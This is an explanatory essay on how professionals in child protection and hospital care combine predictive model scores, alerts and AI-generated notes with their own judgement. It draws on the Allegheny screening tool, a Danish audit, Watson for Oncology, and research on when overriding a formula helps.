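# Human-AI decision-making in social care and healthcare: why model outputs are hard to integrate into professional judgement

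## What professionals decide and what models give them

Social workers, care assessors, nurses and doctors make decisions about individual cases, such as whether to investigate a family, how many hours of home care a widower needs, and whether to start a drug tonight or wait for the blood results. Many now have a computer model available when they decide. A model output is what the system gives them, whether a number, a warning, a suggested action or a page of text. Professional judgement is the trained person's own decision about the case, based on evidence, experience and the circumstances of the person concerned. Whoever makes that decision must be able to justify it to a manager, a court or the family.

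Research on human-AI decision-making studies how professionals use model outputs when they make decisions. Better information sometimes leads to better decisions. In other cases, a model predicts well but the decisions made with it barely change or get worse, as much because of how professionals reason as because of the model.

### Two decisions

Suppose a teacher calls a county child-protection hotline. A seven-year-old boy has come to school hungry three days in a row, in the same clothes, and says that his mother "sleeps all day". The call screener takes down the allegation, identifies the people in the household and looks them up in official records. The records show two earlier reports, both closed without action, and that the mother had drug treatment four years ago. The screener can call the teacher back, but she cannot see inside the home. She must either screen the report in, which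 sends an investigator to the home, or screen it out.

The family is invented, but the steps follow the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' (2024) account of its hotline in Pittsburgh, where staff make more than 80 such decisions a day. A needless investigation frightens a family that may only be poor, and a wrong dismissal leaves a child in danger. Staff can't safely default to either choice, because American agencies screened in 47.1% of the 4.365 million referrals they received in fiscal 2024, according to the federal data in Child Welfare Monitor's *Child Maltreatment 2024* (2026).

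At two in the morning on a surgical ward, a nurse calls the doctor to a 71-year-old woman who had a bowel operation two days ago. Her heart rate has climbed to 112, her blood pressure has fallen, her temperature is 38.1°C and she is confused about where she is. The nurse has looked after her for two nights and says she "isn't right". It could be sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in which case she needs antibiotics quickly. It could also be internal bleeding, a clot in the lung, or dehydration and too much painkiller. Antibiotics don't treat a bleed, and pursuing the wrong explanation would delay the treatment she needs.

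### How they reason

The nurse is doing what the psychologist Gary Klein found fire commanders doing in the 1980s. They recognised the fire as a kind they had met before, thought of the action that usually fits, imagined carrying it out, and went ahead unless they could see it failing. They mostly did not compare options, although Klein had expected them to. Klein called this recognition-primed decision-making. It is fast, but it uses cues that the expert may struggle to put into words, which is a problem when someone else needs those cues written down.

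How far to trust a professional's intuition depends on practice with feedback. Klein and Daniel Kahneman, who started from opposite views of expert intuition, agreed in 2009 that people develop it only where conditions are regular enough to learn from and they find out whether their judgements were right. A ward nurse often finds out by the next morning, but a screener who dismisses a report about a child may never learn what happened to that child.

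The doctor can't rely on recognition alone, because several conditions look alike at that hour. Arthur Elstein and his colleagues, who studied physicians at work in the 1970s, saw them form a handful of hypotheses within minutes and then look for findings that would separate them. A finding is useful to the extent that it helps tell the hypotheses apart. A mild fever hardly helps, since surgery alone can cause one. A falling haemoglobin points to bleeding. A raised lactate, a sign that the body's tissues are under strain, fits both sepsis and bleeding. The well-known weakness of this method is that physicians may stop too early, once the first hypothesis seems to fit.

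The social worker assessing the boy's case has no equivalent of a blood test. A social-work assessment is closer to an account of how a family reached its current situation, which the worker builds, discusses with the family and revises as they respond. The boy may be hungry because his mother works nights, has lost her benefits or has relapsed, and each explanation calls for a different response. The mother will dispute some of the account and may well be right. This work begins at the hotline, even though the family is absent. Kawakami and colleagues observed and interviewed screeners at the Allegheny County Department of Human Services and found that they built causal narratives from the details of each allegation, according to the department's summary of the 2022 study.

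Unaided judgement has weaknesses too. Erin Dalton, the department's director, says in StateScoop's *Why don’t more child welfare agencies use predictive risk models?* that hotline workers ordinarily rely on intuition and that "the gut" is poor at this job. Her department reports that before its screeners had a model, they sent investigators out on nearly half of the lowest-risk reports and dismissed a quarter of the highest-risk ones. "Risk" here appears to mean the model's own score, so these figures are evidence of poor screening only if the score measures the right thing. The department also found that different screeners decided inconsistently, which is hard to defend on any measure because families with the same facts should not be treated differently depending on who answers the phone.

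### Discretion

Who picks up the phone matters because professionals have discretion, meaning they can choose between the actions that the law and their employer permit. Discretion is central to *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the political scientist Michael Lipsky's book about police officers, teachers, social workers and others who deliver public services in person. Legislators cannot write a rule for every family, so these workers' combined choices become the policy that the public actually gets. The workers cope with too many cases, too little time and conflicting goals by inventing routines and shortcuts.

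Discretion can help or harm a family. It lets a screener consider that the boy's mother works nights, but it also lets a tired screener dismiss the report about her son at the end of a shift. Pennsylvania law leaves counties free to investigate or dismiss "general protective service" reports, the category that would cover a call like the teacher's. On the ward, the doctor chooses within limits set by clinical standards and hospital protocols. A model can give professionals one more piece of information to weigh, but managers can also use it to narrow their discretion. A professional handed a new score will want to know which use managers intend.

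### Four kinds of output

A *risk score* is a number or band that ranks a case or estimates a probability. For example, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, the model used at the Pittsburgh hotline, gives scores from 1 to 20. The person reading the score has to work out what event it refers to, how much weight to give it alongside everything else in the case, and what to do, since the score does not specify an action.

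An *alert* interrupts a professional when a model's score crosses a threshold. Someone else chose that threshold, perhaps a vendor or a hospital committee. A doctor who gets a sepsis alert has to break off from another patient, decide whether the flagged patient needs a visit now, and often record a reason for not acting.

A *recommendation* is an output that specifies an action, such as giving antibiotics, investigating, or offering ten hours of care. The professional can accept, reject or modify it. A recommendation combines a forecast with a judgement about which errors matter more. Somebody has already weighed a missed infection against a needless course of antibiotics, for example, and a doctor who accepts the predicted probability of infection may still disagree with the recommendation because they would weigh those errors differently.

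*Generated text* requires an unusual kind of checking. The note-taking tools described in *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (Meers, Leishman and Salter, 2026) record an assessment meeting, transcribe it and summarise it into a standard template. The social worker then has to check the draft against her own memory and notice what is missing. Durham University's *Ambient scribes as narrative technologies* compares such a tool to a second clinician in the room, because it selects and reformulates what people said. A line such as "mother appeared overwhelmed" may be wording that nobody in the meeting used. *Emerging AI issues and trends in adult social care* (Lacey, 2026), a briefing based on discussions with English councils and suppliers, reports that participants asked for help in distinguishing transcription from inference and decision support.

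The same calculation can reach a professional in several of these forms, and each form gives them a different task. A 12% risk of sepsis can appear as a score in a corner of the screen, trigger an alert because the hospital set its alert threshold at 10%, or open a pre-filled antibiotic order.

### What "accurate" means

Four measures recur in arguments about such tools. To illustrate them, suppose a model checks 1,000 ward patients for sepsis one night and either flags each patient or doesn't.

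- **Base rate** is how common the condition is in the group: 20 of the 1,000 patients have sepsis, or 2%.
- **Sensitivity** is the share of people with the condition whom the model flags: 16 of those 20, or 80%.
- **Specificity** is the share of people without the condition whom the model leaves alone: 882 of the other 980, or 90%.
- **Calibration** is the match between stated probabilities and what happens: of 100 patients with a stated risk of 10%, about 10 turn out to have sepsis.

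In a unit where 20 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, a model with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags 16 patients with sepsis and 98 without it, so only 14% of its alerts are right. In a unit where 200 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, a model with the same sensitivity and specificity flags 160 patients correctly and 80 wrongly, so two in three alerts are right. The difference comes entirely from the base rate, so a doctor who knows only the model's sensitivity can infer little about whether a particular alert is right.

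Good calibration isn't enough either, because a model that gave every patient on the first ward a risk of 2% would be perfectly calibrated but useless for decisions about individual patients. The four measures hardly apply to generated text, where the error may be one invented clause or omission in an otherwise accurate page. Participants in Lacey's discussions wanted councils to monitor transcripts and summaries separately and to watch for critical omissions.

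### Where the tools are in use

Predictive tools estimate something about a person, and they produce scores, alerts and many recommendations. They are common in American hospitals. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the federal health-technology office, reports that 71% of hospitals had predictive AI integrated with the electronic health record in 2024, up from 66% the year before. Of the hospitals with such tools, 92% used them to predict inpatients' risks or the course of their illness, as a sepsis model does, and fewer than half used them to recommend treatments. Among hospitals that belong to a larger system, 86% had predictive AI, compared with 37% of independent hospitals. Only about half of the hospitals surveyed responded. The survey closed in September 2024, so the share in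 2026 is probably higher.

Most child protection agencies in the United States still assess risk with manual questionnaires that have preset weights, according to *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (2026), a brief from the Administration for Children and Families (ACF). ACF, the federal agency responsible for child welfare, wants states to switch to predictive models, which it describes in the brief as more accurate and more consistent. StateScoop reported that when ACF convened 21 state and local agencies in late 2025, only four of the states represented had counties that used such models. ACF has since awarded $6 million for three-year pilots in eight states, the District of Columbia and the Muscogee Creek Nation, due to begin on 30 September 2026 (StateScoop, *ACF awards $6M for testing predictive analytics in 10 child welfare jurisdictions*). Some of the recipients will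 use models to sort hotline calls.

In 2018, 53 of England's 152 local authorities were using predictive tools, according to a count cited in *Reimagining AI in Social Work* (Wassall, Ashurst and colleagues, 2024). The paper also cites the case of Hackney, a London council that halted its predictive system after a public backlash and said it had not brought the expected benefits. Generative tools, which produce new text from patterns in existing data, are now spreading. They are the most used type of AI in social work, according to Social Work England's *The emerging use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in social work*, which draws on research from spring 2025. Of the 155 social workers who answered its survey, 40% had used AI at their employer's direction and 24% had used generative AI without such direction. One transcription tool was in use in 85 local authorities last year, according to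 *Scribe and prejudice?* (Parker, 2026), by Imogen Parker of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body. Much less is known about the companies and charities that provide care; *Clear the fog* (Lobont, 2026) finds poor understanding of how, or whether, they use AI.

Hospitals are also adopting generative AI. According to the survey in Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*, 31.5% of US hospitals had it built into their health record systems in 2024, and another 24.7% planned to have it within a year.

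Social workers view algorithmic decision systems and administrative tools very differently. Wassall and colleagues interviewed 13 British social-work professionals in early 2023 and found that all of them were averse to algorithmic decision systems but keen on anything that would cut administration. The sample is too small to prove much, but the regulator's larger survey leans the same way, with 83% seeing potential to reduce paperwork and 48% seeing a capacity to aid decisions. The more popular tools seem to leave the decision to the professional, but they may still influence it, because producing a summary involves many choices about what to include.

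### Accurate outputs, unchanged decisions

Alex Adams, who heads ACF, told StateScoop that the new pilots are about "decision support, not decision making". This leaves the decisions to professionals, but accuracy figures don't show whether the support helps. Chang and colleagues found that 82% of American hospitals with predictive AI had evaluated at least some of it for accuracy. Such an evaluation compares predictions with outcomes across all patients, whereas patients can benefit only from decisions that the output changes.

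Suppose a doctor working alone is right in 85 cases out of 100 and a model is right in 90. After seeing the model's output, the doctor changes her mind in four cases, correcting two errors and making two new ones. She is still right in 85 cases, so her patients are no better off overall, even though the model is more accurate than she is.

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) used verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions, which are better evidence than asking them afterwards. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and disregarded those in the middle. When a score differed from their own view, they attributed the difference to the model's reliance on historical data and its lack of context. They were unlikely to change their decision, though they weren't resisting the scores on principle. The transcripts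 cannot show whether the scores should have had more influence, since a caseworker is right to set aside a misleading score.

Model outputs can help professionals. Jason Baron, an economist at Duke University, ran a randomised trial in Northampton County, Pennsylvania, in which a model flagged high-risk families to supervisors and caseworkers. He told StateScoop that fewer children in the treatment group were referred to the agency again. But even a correct prediction may not help with the decision at hand. On a hospital ward, a correct sepsis alert may arrive after the doctor has started antibiotics. At a child welfare hotline, a correct high score may repeat what the screener has already read in earlier reports, or it may predict an event some way off when the screener has to decide whether anyone should visit the child this week.

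## The question the model answers and the question the professional asks

Developers of a predictive model must choose a *prediction target*, the event or label the model will predict. Past records have to contain the target, but no agency has a record of every neglected child, and no hospital knows which patients would have done better on another drug. Developers therefore tend to use a *proxy*, a recorded event that stands in for the unrecorded thing they care about. For example, child protection agencies record court-ordered removals from home, and insurers record what they spend on each patient.

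A proxy can differ from what the professional needs to know in three ways. It may measure a different outcome, such as removal by a court, which never happens to some children who are in danger. It may cover a different period, such as the next two years when the professional has to decide about tonight. It may record what earlier professionals did, which depended partly on need and partly on which families came to their notice and what help they could offer.

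A model can predict its target accurately and still mislead. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to pick patients for extra help with complex conditions. The algorithm predicted future costs about equally well for Black and white patients. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. Ranking patients by their health would have raised the Black share of those picked from 17.7% to 46.5%.

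### How the Allegheny tool works

The Pittsburgh hotline has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016. A team led by Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology built it from nearly 77,000 referrals made between 2010 and 2014, using about 800 facts available when each call came in. They came from a county data warehouse that links child-welfare files to other agencies' records. *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2018), an evaluation of the launch by the consulting firm Hornby Zeller Associates, lists the prison and juvenile justice systems, public welfare and mental health services among the sources.

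The first version of the model predicted whether a child would be referred again and whether the child would be removed from home. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services later dropped the re-referral prediction because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect. Anyone can make a referral by phone. The model now predicts only whether a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years of the report.

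When a call comes in, the screener enters the people in the household and the type of allegation, then runs the tool. The tool retrieves their records, weights each fact it uses and converts the result into the 1-to-20 score. Past referrals raise the score, and a baby raises it more than a teenager does. In 2018 the developers added the type of allegation, as a broad category such as "neglect", and stopped using public welfare records.

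County policy then attaches an action to some of the scores. Under the rules in force in April 2024, if the score is 18 to 20 and a child under 16 lives in the household, the software shows a "high-risk protocol" message instead of the number and preselects an investigation. If the score is 1 to 12 and no child is under seven, it shows a "low-risk protocol" message and preselects dismissal. Supervisors can override either default, and regularly do. The investigator who visits the family never sees the score, which reduces the risk that someone will seek to remove a child because of the score itself.

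Allegheny County's public web page about the model, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". The county cares about harm, but the model predicts removal from the home. Removal has some merit as a proxy for harm because it requires a judge's order, which is a much higher standard than a phone call reporting a concern. Vaithianathan and colleagues also reported in *JAMA Pediatrics* in 2020 that children with the highest scores had more hospital visits for injuries. Still, a screener who relies on the web page's description will think the score measures harm directly.

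### What the screeners wanted to know

For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) spent about 37 hours at the Allegheny hotline, observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors. They watched the screeners take 32 calls and asked them to think aloud as they made recommendations. The study was small and covered only one office, but the researchers observed staff using the tool on the job, five years after its launch.

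Both screeners and supervisors said they based their decisions on evidence of immediate danger. One screener said the two-year risk of removal sometimes had "very little to do with immediate safety". A supervisor gave the example of a teenager who was reported only for missing school but whose score is high because of the family's dealings with other services. Another worker pointed out that the agency's involvement makes removal more likely, because "we're the only ones that can remove the children".

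Managers had tended to see this as a lack of trust. In a 2018 interview, a deputy director of the department said that screeners wanted to focus on the immediate allegation, and that getting them to trust the score was "a process". Kawakami and colleagues found that some workers rejected the idea of screening on long-term risk. Others were willing to consider it, but nobody had made clear to them how to combine it with the question of whether the child was safe now. Training could help the second group weigh a two-year forecast, but it won't settle the first group's disagreement about what a hotline is for.

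### Two families

Suppose two calls reach the hotline on the same evening. A school reports that Dana, who is 15, has missed nine days this month. Her family has eleven earlier referrals, her father has been in jail, and a court placed her older brother in foster care. Then a neighbour reports finding Leo, who is four, alone on the stairs at nine at night while his father lay drunk inside and would not wake. Leo's family moved to the county in the spring and has no records there.

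Now suppose someone could follow 100 families like each of these and write down what happened.

| | Child in danger tonight | Court removes a child within two years |
|---|---|---|
| Families like Dana's | 1 in 100 | 40 in 100 |
| Families like Leo's | 30 in 100 | 5 in 100 |

In families like Dana's, the trouble builds up slowly until a judge steps in, while in most families like Leo's, a mother or grandmother takes over the next morning and the crisis passes. A well-calibrated model would therefore give Dana's family a high score, say 19, and Leo's a low one, say 6 (both figures are invented). The screener would worry far more about Leo, and neither the model nor the screener would be wrong.

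Better data would not resolve the disagreement. Even with full transcripts of both calls, a model that predicts removal from the home would still rank Dana's family higher. The disagreement comes from the choice of what to predict, so a screener who blames a defective model, or a manager who blames a stubborn screener, will try to fix the wrong thing.

Under the 2024 rules, the software would preselect an investigation for Dana but nothing for Leo, because the low-risk default doesn't apply to households with a child under seven. That age limit guards against the worse of the two possible mistakes. Dana's score might still be useful as a reason to offer her family help. Allegheny County says staff can also use the score when considering services and less intrusive support, although the high-risk default leads to an investigation.

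### Selective labels

A removal can appear in the records only if someone investigated the family first. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem, because they see the outcome only for cases somebody acted on.

Of 1,000 hypothetical past referrals, screeners investigated 500, and courts removed 50 children. Nobody visited the other 500 families, where 30 children were living in conditions that would have led a judge to remove them. Unless a later call led to a visit, the files show no removal for any of the 30. If the developers count those children as safe, the model learns that homes like theirs are low-risk, and its scores repeat the screeners' mistakes. Training only on the 500 investigated cases avoids this problem but leaves the developers with little evidence about the kinds of call that screeners used to dismiss. The Allegheny model has this second problem because it estimates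 the chance of removal if staff screen the referral in. Checking its scores against past removals can't reveal children like these 30 either, so outside evidence such as hospital injuries is valuable.

In medicine, treatment can hide the risk a patient would face without it. Rich Caruana and colleagues' *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) describes a model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who had asthma. Patients with asthma had died less often in the training data because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A doctor who used the prediction to decide whom to treat at home would have denied these patients the care that had lowered their risk.

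### Targets closer to the social worker's question

If the problem is the outcome a model predicts, an obvious remedy is to let practitioners choose it. What Works for Children's Social Care, an English research centre, did this in pilots with four local authorities, and staff at each authority chose two outcomes. CYP Now's *Machine learning in children's services* (2021) describes the design. Each model predicted whether a case would escalate, at a point where a social worker was deciding whether and how far to intervene. The data covered between three and seven years.

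In results published in 2020, none of the eight models reached the 65% threshold the researchers had set for success, according to the University of Oxford's *Automating analysis*, a summary of a talk by Michael Sanders, the centre's director. When a model flagged a child, it was wrong about six times in ten, according to Community Care's *‘No evidence’ machine learning works well in children’s social care, study finds*. The models also missed four in five of the children at risk, a figure quoted in Rights for Children's *Bad decisions*. At those rates, if 100 children's cases were going to escalate, a model would flag 20 of them, miss the other 80, and wrongly flag 30 more children. A social worker would therefore have been seriously mistaken to take the absence of a flag as reassurance. Adding the text of social workers' reports did not reliably improve the results.

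Sanders said it was now up to anyone claiming that such models work to publish the evidence. Wajid Shafiq, chief executive of Xantura, which sells predictive tools to councils, replied that the study had not shown that machine learning can't work, and pointed to the range of data in his company's own projects. He is right about what the study showed, but more data does not guarantee better predictions. In an American contest, 160 research teams tried to predict children's life outcomes from rich data on thousands of families, and the best entries barely beat a simple benchmark. Later models for identifying English teenagers who might need early help also flagged many who probably did not.

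Removal seems easier to predict. Researchers in California compared a model like Allegheny's with the manual questionnaire already in use there. Of the 7% of children the model ranked highest, 74.9% entered foster care, compared with 50.3% of an equally large group picked by the questionnaire. But foster care may be predictable partly because it results from agencies' own decisions. A long file raises the score and may also make the next caseworker more likely to ask for a removal. The English outcomes were closer to what a social worker wants to know, but the models could not predict them well.

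### A label that counted help as harm

Danish social workers must assess each notification of concern about a child within 24 hours, and notifications rose by 41.8% between 2015 and 2019. A Danish research team, inspired by the Allegheny tool, built a model called Decision Support to help them. Hansen, Sinatra and Sekara (2024) obtained the model's formula through a freedom of information request and audited it in *Failing Our Youngest*.

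The developers trained it on about 120,000 notifications from 2014 and 2015. They counted a child as maltreated if any of three things happened within 180 days:

- the authorities placed the child outside the home;
- they received a severe notification, meaning physical or sexual abuse, a parent's substance abuse, or a crime committed *by* the child;
- the municipality started a preventive measure, a legal category that runs from practical help for the family to foster care.

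Only the second of these contains direct allegations of abuse, and it also contains the child's own offences. The third can record that a family accepted help, but not that a richer family paid for the same help privately. The documents don't show whether the developers left out the mildest measures, such as a place in a youth club.

The finished model used nine facts, and age had the largest weight. In the published formula, being thirteen years older adds about as much to the raw score as a report of physical or sexual abuse. When the auditors tested the model on invented cases, a newborn whose parents had been reported for substance abuse scored 6 out of 10, and a 12-year-old reported for something like skipping school scored 7. The auditors think older children score higher mainly because Danish authorities receive more notifications about them. Counting teenagers' crimes as maltreatment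 probably also raised their scores.

Some of the audit's examples are weaker evidence than they appear. A 17-year-old with no notifications scores 8, but caseworkers would never score such a child, because they use the tool only when a notification arrives. The auditors had no access to the training data, so they could not measure how often the scores were wrong. They did not need that data for the examples of the newborn and the 12-year-old, where the problem is visible in the formula.

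Caseworkers in two municipalities tried the model on 208 cases between November 2018 and February 2019, and changed their ratings in 21% of them after seeing the model's score. One caseworker gave a two-year-old referred for suspected neglect a risk rating of 9, and kept it after seeing that the model's score was 1. Another raised the rating for a 16-year-old reported for a crime from 4 to 8 after seeing the model's score of 10. Caseworkers told a researcher that they first ask whether the child is safe now, and then what will happen in the long run if nobody helps the family. Hansen and colleagues conclude that one risk model can't serve for both questions.

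The same caseworkers could also make the model look right. If a score of 10 leads a caseworker to place a child in care, the placement counts as a correct prediction, whether or not the child was in danger. The developers have since built a new version and report that it ranks cases better, but better ranking doesn't by itself correct the labels. By the time of the audit, further pilots were on hold because legal experts doubted that testing the model on real cases was lawful.

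### One hospital's preferences

IBM's Watson for Oncology gave cancer doctors a list of treatment options for each patient, sorted into recommended, worth considering and to be avoided. Its labels came from the opinions of the specialists who trained it at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. Casey Ross and Ike Swetlitz, who investigated the product for the health news site STAT in 2017 and 2018, reported that its advice rested on those specialists' preferences and that many of the training cases were invented patients. In effect, the model's target was the treatment that a doctor at this one hospital would choose.

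An oncologist elsewhere asks instead which treatment is best for her patient, given the national guidelines, the drugs the insurer will pay for and how far the patient can travel. Unsurprisingly, Watson's agreement with local doctors varied from place to place. At a hospital in Bengaluru, the options Watson recommended or listed for consideration included the local specialists' choice in 93% of 638 breast cancer cases. At a Korean hospital, its recommended option matched what doctors had done for 49% of 656 patients with colon cancer.

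Both figures are hard to interpret. High agreement with local doctors doesn't show that patients do better and suggests that the doctors learned little new, while low agreement doesn't show who was wrong. Andrew Seidman, one of the Sloan Kettering trainers, defended the hospital's influence by saying that its bias came from vast experience. That argument is reasonable for a small hospital with no breast cancer specialist, as long as the doctor there understands that she is getting a distant colleague's opinion. A hospital that bought the product expecting a neutral reading of the world's medical evidence was also getting Sloan Kettering's opinion.

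Ross and Swetlitz also reported that internal IBM documents described "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations, which differences in local practice do not excuse. In 2022 IBM sold most of its Watson Health business to an investment firm.

### What a hurried screener lacks

Defenders of the Allegheny tool can accept much of this and still argue that the two-year target is the right one. The screener already knows how to ask whether a child is safe tonight, but she may lack the long-term view that the designers chose the target to provide. Chronic neglect often reaches a hotline as a string of minor calls, each easy to dismiss on its own. In *Algorithmic constructions of risk* (Ratner and Elmholdt, 2023), a Danish municipal manager similarly argues that prediction would let the municipality step in earlier and more gently. FREOPP (2026), an American think tank, stresses that frontline staff must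 judge quickly from partial records while handling too many cases.

The hotline's own history supports them. Before the tool was introduced, screeners told Hornby Zeller Associates that searching the data warehouse took 10 to 15 minutes, and some said that a family with a long history could take an hour or several. The whole referral took 25 to 35 minutes on average. Some screeners searched the warehouse for fewer than half their reports. The families whose history mattered most had the files that took longest to read, and a program can go through those files in moments.

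Staff do use the score this way. All four supervisors and some of the screeners told Kawakami and colleagues that it helped when they were unsure, and one screener followed it more when in a hurry. The argument is weakest for staff in a hurry, because they have the least time to remember that the score predicts removal. One screener had said the score never changed her recommendation, but the researchers watched her switch from dismissal to investigation after seeing a high one. That score was below the level at which the software preselects an investigation.

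*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports the best test so far, which randomised whether the Colorado workers who decide on investigations could see a similar tool's long-range score. Showing them the score apparently made children safer. Child injuries fell by 29%, and the researchers measured injuries using health data, so the agency could not have produced the fall simply by investigating or removing more children.

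Unexpectedly, workers with the tool did better than the tool would have done alone. They shifted investigations towards children who were more likely to come to harm, whatever their score, and looked harder at the other information in front of them. *Better Together?* attributes this success partly to the workers having information the tool lacked and understanding what went into the tool, conditions that not every agency will share. Haim (2026) describes recent research on child protection as mixed, with some studies finding better accuracy and others finding closer surveillance of poor families.

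The Colorado result is a good reason to show screeners a score but a weaker reason to preselect an investigation, since the gain did not depend on workers following the score. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services has raised the possibility of showing several scores for different outcomes instead of one. Dana's screener might then see a high chance of removal next to a low chance of injury, if the county can predict injuries well enough to score them.

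## What the professional knows and the model does not

The Colorado workers made better decisions without simply following the score. This is surprising because seventy years of research on prediction suggest that people usually do worse when they depart from a good formula.

### The case for following the formula

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared forecasts about people made by clinicians, who weigh the facts in their heads, with forecasts made by formulas, which combine the facts by a fixed rule. He found about twenty studies that had tried both methods on the same question, such as which prisoners would break parole or which students would pass a course. In all but one, the formula did at least as well as the clinician.

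In 2000, William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies from medicine and psychology that compared professionals' judgements with those of statistical formulas. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate. Depending on the counting method, the formulas clearly won in 33% to 47% of the studies and the professionals in 6% to 16%, with the rest close to a draw. Experienced professionals did no better against the formulas than novices. Professionals also did worse relative to the formulas when the evidence included an interview, which seems to count against the idea that their extra insight comes from meeting people.

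Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl explained the pattern in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989). A formula always gives the same answer to the same facts, while a person's answer shifts with tiredness or the memory of the last case. People give weight to facts that merely seem important, whereas a formula's weights come from recorded outcomes. People can't correct their habits if they never find out how their cases ended.

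Dawes, Faust and Meehl doubted that showing a professional the formula's answer combines the strengths of both. One of their examples was Lewis Goldberg's simple rule for telling psychosis from neurosis by scores on a personality questionnaire. The rule was right about 70% of the time, and the best of the psychologists he tested was right 67% of the time. When psychologists saw the rule's answer and could depart from it, most of them improved, but none did as well as the rule.

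The argument's only other premise is moral. If following the formula leads to fewer errors, and each error affects a patient or a child, a professional who prefers her own judgement needs a better reason than that using it feels more humane.

This argument is strong, especially to a manager who has watched tired screeners contradict each other. But it depends on the formula predicting something that matters. It is also mainly about who better combines a given set of facts, so it does not settle what a professional should do when she knows an important fact that the formula was not given.

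### Broken legs

In Meehl's example of such a fact, a formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but his doctor then mentions that the professor has just broken his leg. The formula doesn't take broken legs into account, so any sensible person would abandon its forecast.

The broken leg is an example of *private information*, something the professional knows about a case that the model was not given. On a surgical ward, the laboratory might phone to say that the blood sample that triggered a sepsis alert came from another patient. At a child-protection hotline, a caller might mention that the mother's violent boyfriend went to prison on Tuesday, before any record of it reaches the county's data warehouse.

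The broken leg justifies an override because it is certain, it nearly settles the question, and the formula does not already include it. Many reasons for overriding are weaker. A mother who sounded evasive to a screener may have been frightened. A screener who raises her estimate because of the mother's old drug treatment may be counting it twice, since the score can already include it.

Meehl worried that people would make too many exceptions to formulas. In a 1957 essay he advised overriding a formula when the situation is as clear as a broken leg, and otherwise "very, very seldom". Dawes, Faust and Meehl later wrote that clinicians who were free to override a formula did so too often, and introduced more errors than they corrected. They said clinicians who overrode it more sparingly might do better than the formula, but that nobody had tested this properly.

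### When overriding helps

A professional has to be sparing in overriding a model. Suppose a model answers yes or no in 1,000 cases and gets 200 wrong, and that a wrong yes is as bad as a wrong no. A professional overrides it in 200 cases. Each override either corrects an error or creates one, because there are only two possible answers.

| How she chooses her 200 overrides | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Errors left |
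|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 40 | 160 | 320 |
| Well enough to break even | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Well enough to catch 120 errors | 120 | 80 | 160 |

The model is wrong in one case in five, so random overrides correct an error only one time in five, and total errors rise from 200 to 320. If 120 of her 200 overrides correct an error, the total falls to 160. An override policy therefore reduces errors only if the model is wrong in more than half of the overridden cases.

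The more accurate the model, the harder it is for a professional to improve on it by overriding it. If the model errs in 200 cases out of 1,000, she has to find a group of cases where it errs half the time, or two and a half times as often as usual. If it errs in only 50, she needs a group where it errs ten times as often as usual. Even a professional who would get 300 cases wrong on her own can improve on a model that gets 200 wrong, provided she overrides it only where she has a "broken leg", a decisive fact that the model lacks.

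In child protection, missing a child in danger and investigating a family needlessly are rarely equally bad. If missing a child is as bad as four needless investigations, overriding a recommendation to dismiss is justified when such recommendations are wrong in more than one case in five, while overriding a recommendation to investigate is justified only when they are wrong in more than four in five. A screener who adds investigations freely and removes them reluctantly may therefore be applying the right standard to both kinds of recommendation.

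The scores show why the two kinds of error should not be weighted equally. In the Colorado county that Grimon and Mills studied, a child with the top score of 20 had a predicted 48% chance of removal from home within two years, and a child with a score of 15 had a 14% chance. If every investigation without a later removal counts as an error, most investigations of top-scoring children are errors. A supervisor could then pass the more-than-half test by cancelling those investigations at random, which no hotline would accept.

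### A software fault in Pittsburgh

A fault in the Allegheny tool let researchers test whether screeners can tell when a score is wrong. Until February 2019, the software sometimes miscalculated the score's inputs, usually by entering a zero where the true figure was higher. Screeners didn't know about the fault, but they could look up the correct records in the databases. Researchers later recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones screeners had seen.

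*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that screeners were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even where dismissing the report required a supervisor's approval.

The effect was mostly in one direction. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) compared 14,475 referrals from December 2016 to July 2018, adjusting for the displayed score and recorded features such as the children's ages and the allegations. When the displayed score was too low, staff investigated about 12 percentage points more often than when it was correct. When it was too high, they investigated about 4 points less often, with no clear difference for referrals below the high-risk default level. Screeners may find it harder to notice that a score is too high, or they may prefer investigating needlessly to missing a child,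 a preference that is defensible given the four-to-one weighting above.

The fault in effect created broken-leg cases, because it left facts out of the calculation that the screeners could still read for themselves. They could make up for the error without noticing it, just by reading the file and listening to the caller. This is good evidence against following the score automatically, since software will go wrong again somewhere. It is weaker evidence that screeners can improve on a correctly calculated score, because a score counted as "wrong" here if it differed from the correct calculation, whether or not a child came to harm.

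Cheng and Chouldechova found no sign that senior screeners coped best with the fault, as would be expected if spotting exceptions were a skill that comes with years on the job. The 11 screeners who had done the job before the tool arrived, the 16 who joined afterwards and the 49 temporary workers all compensated by about the same amount for scores that were too low.

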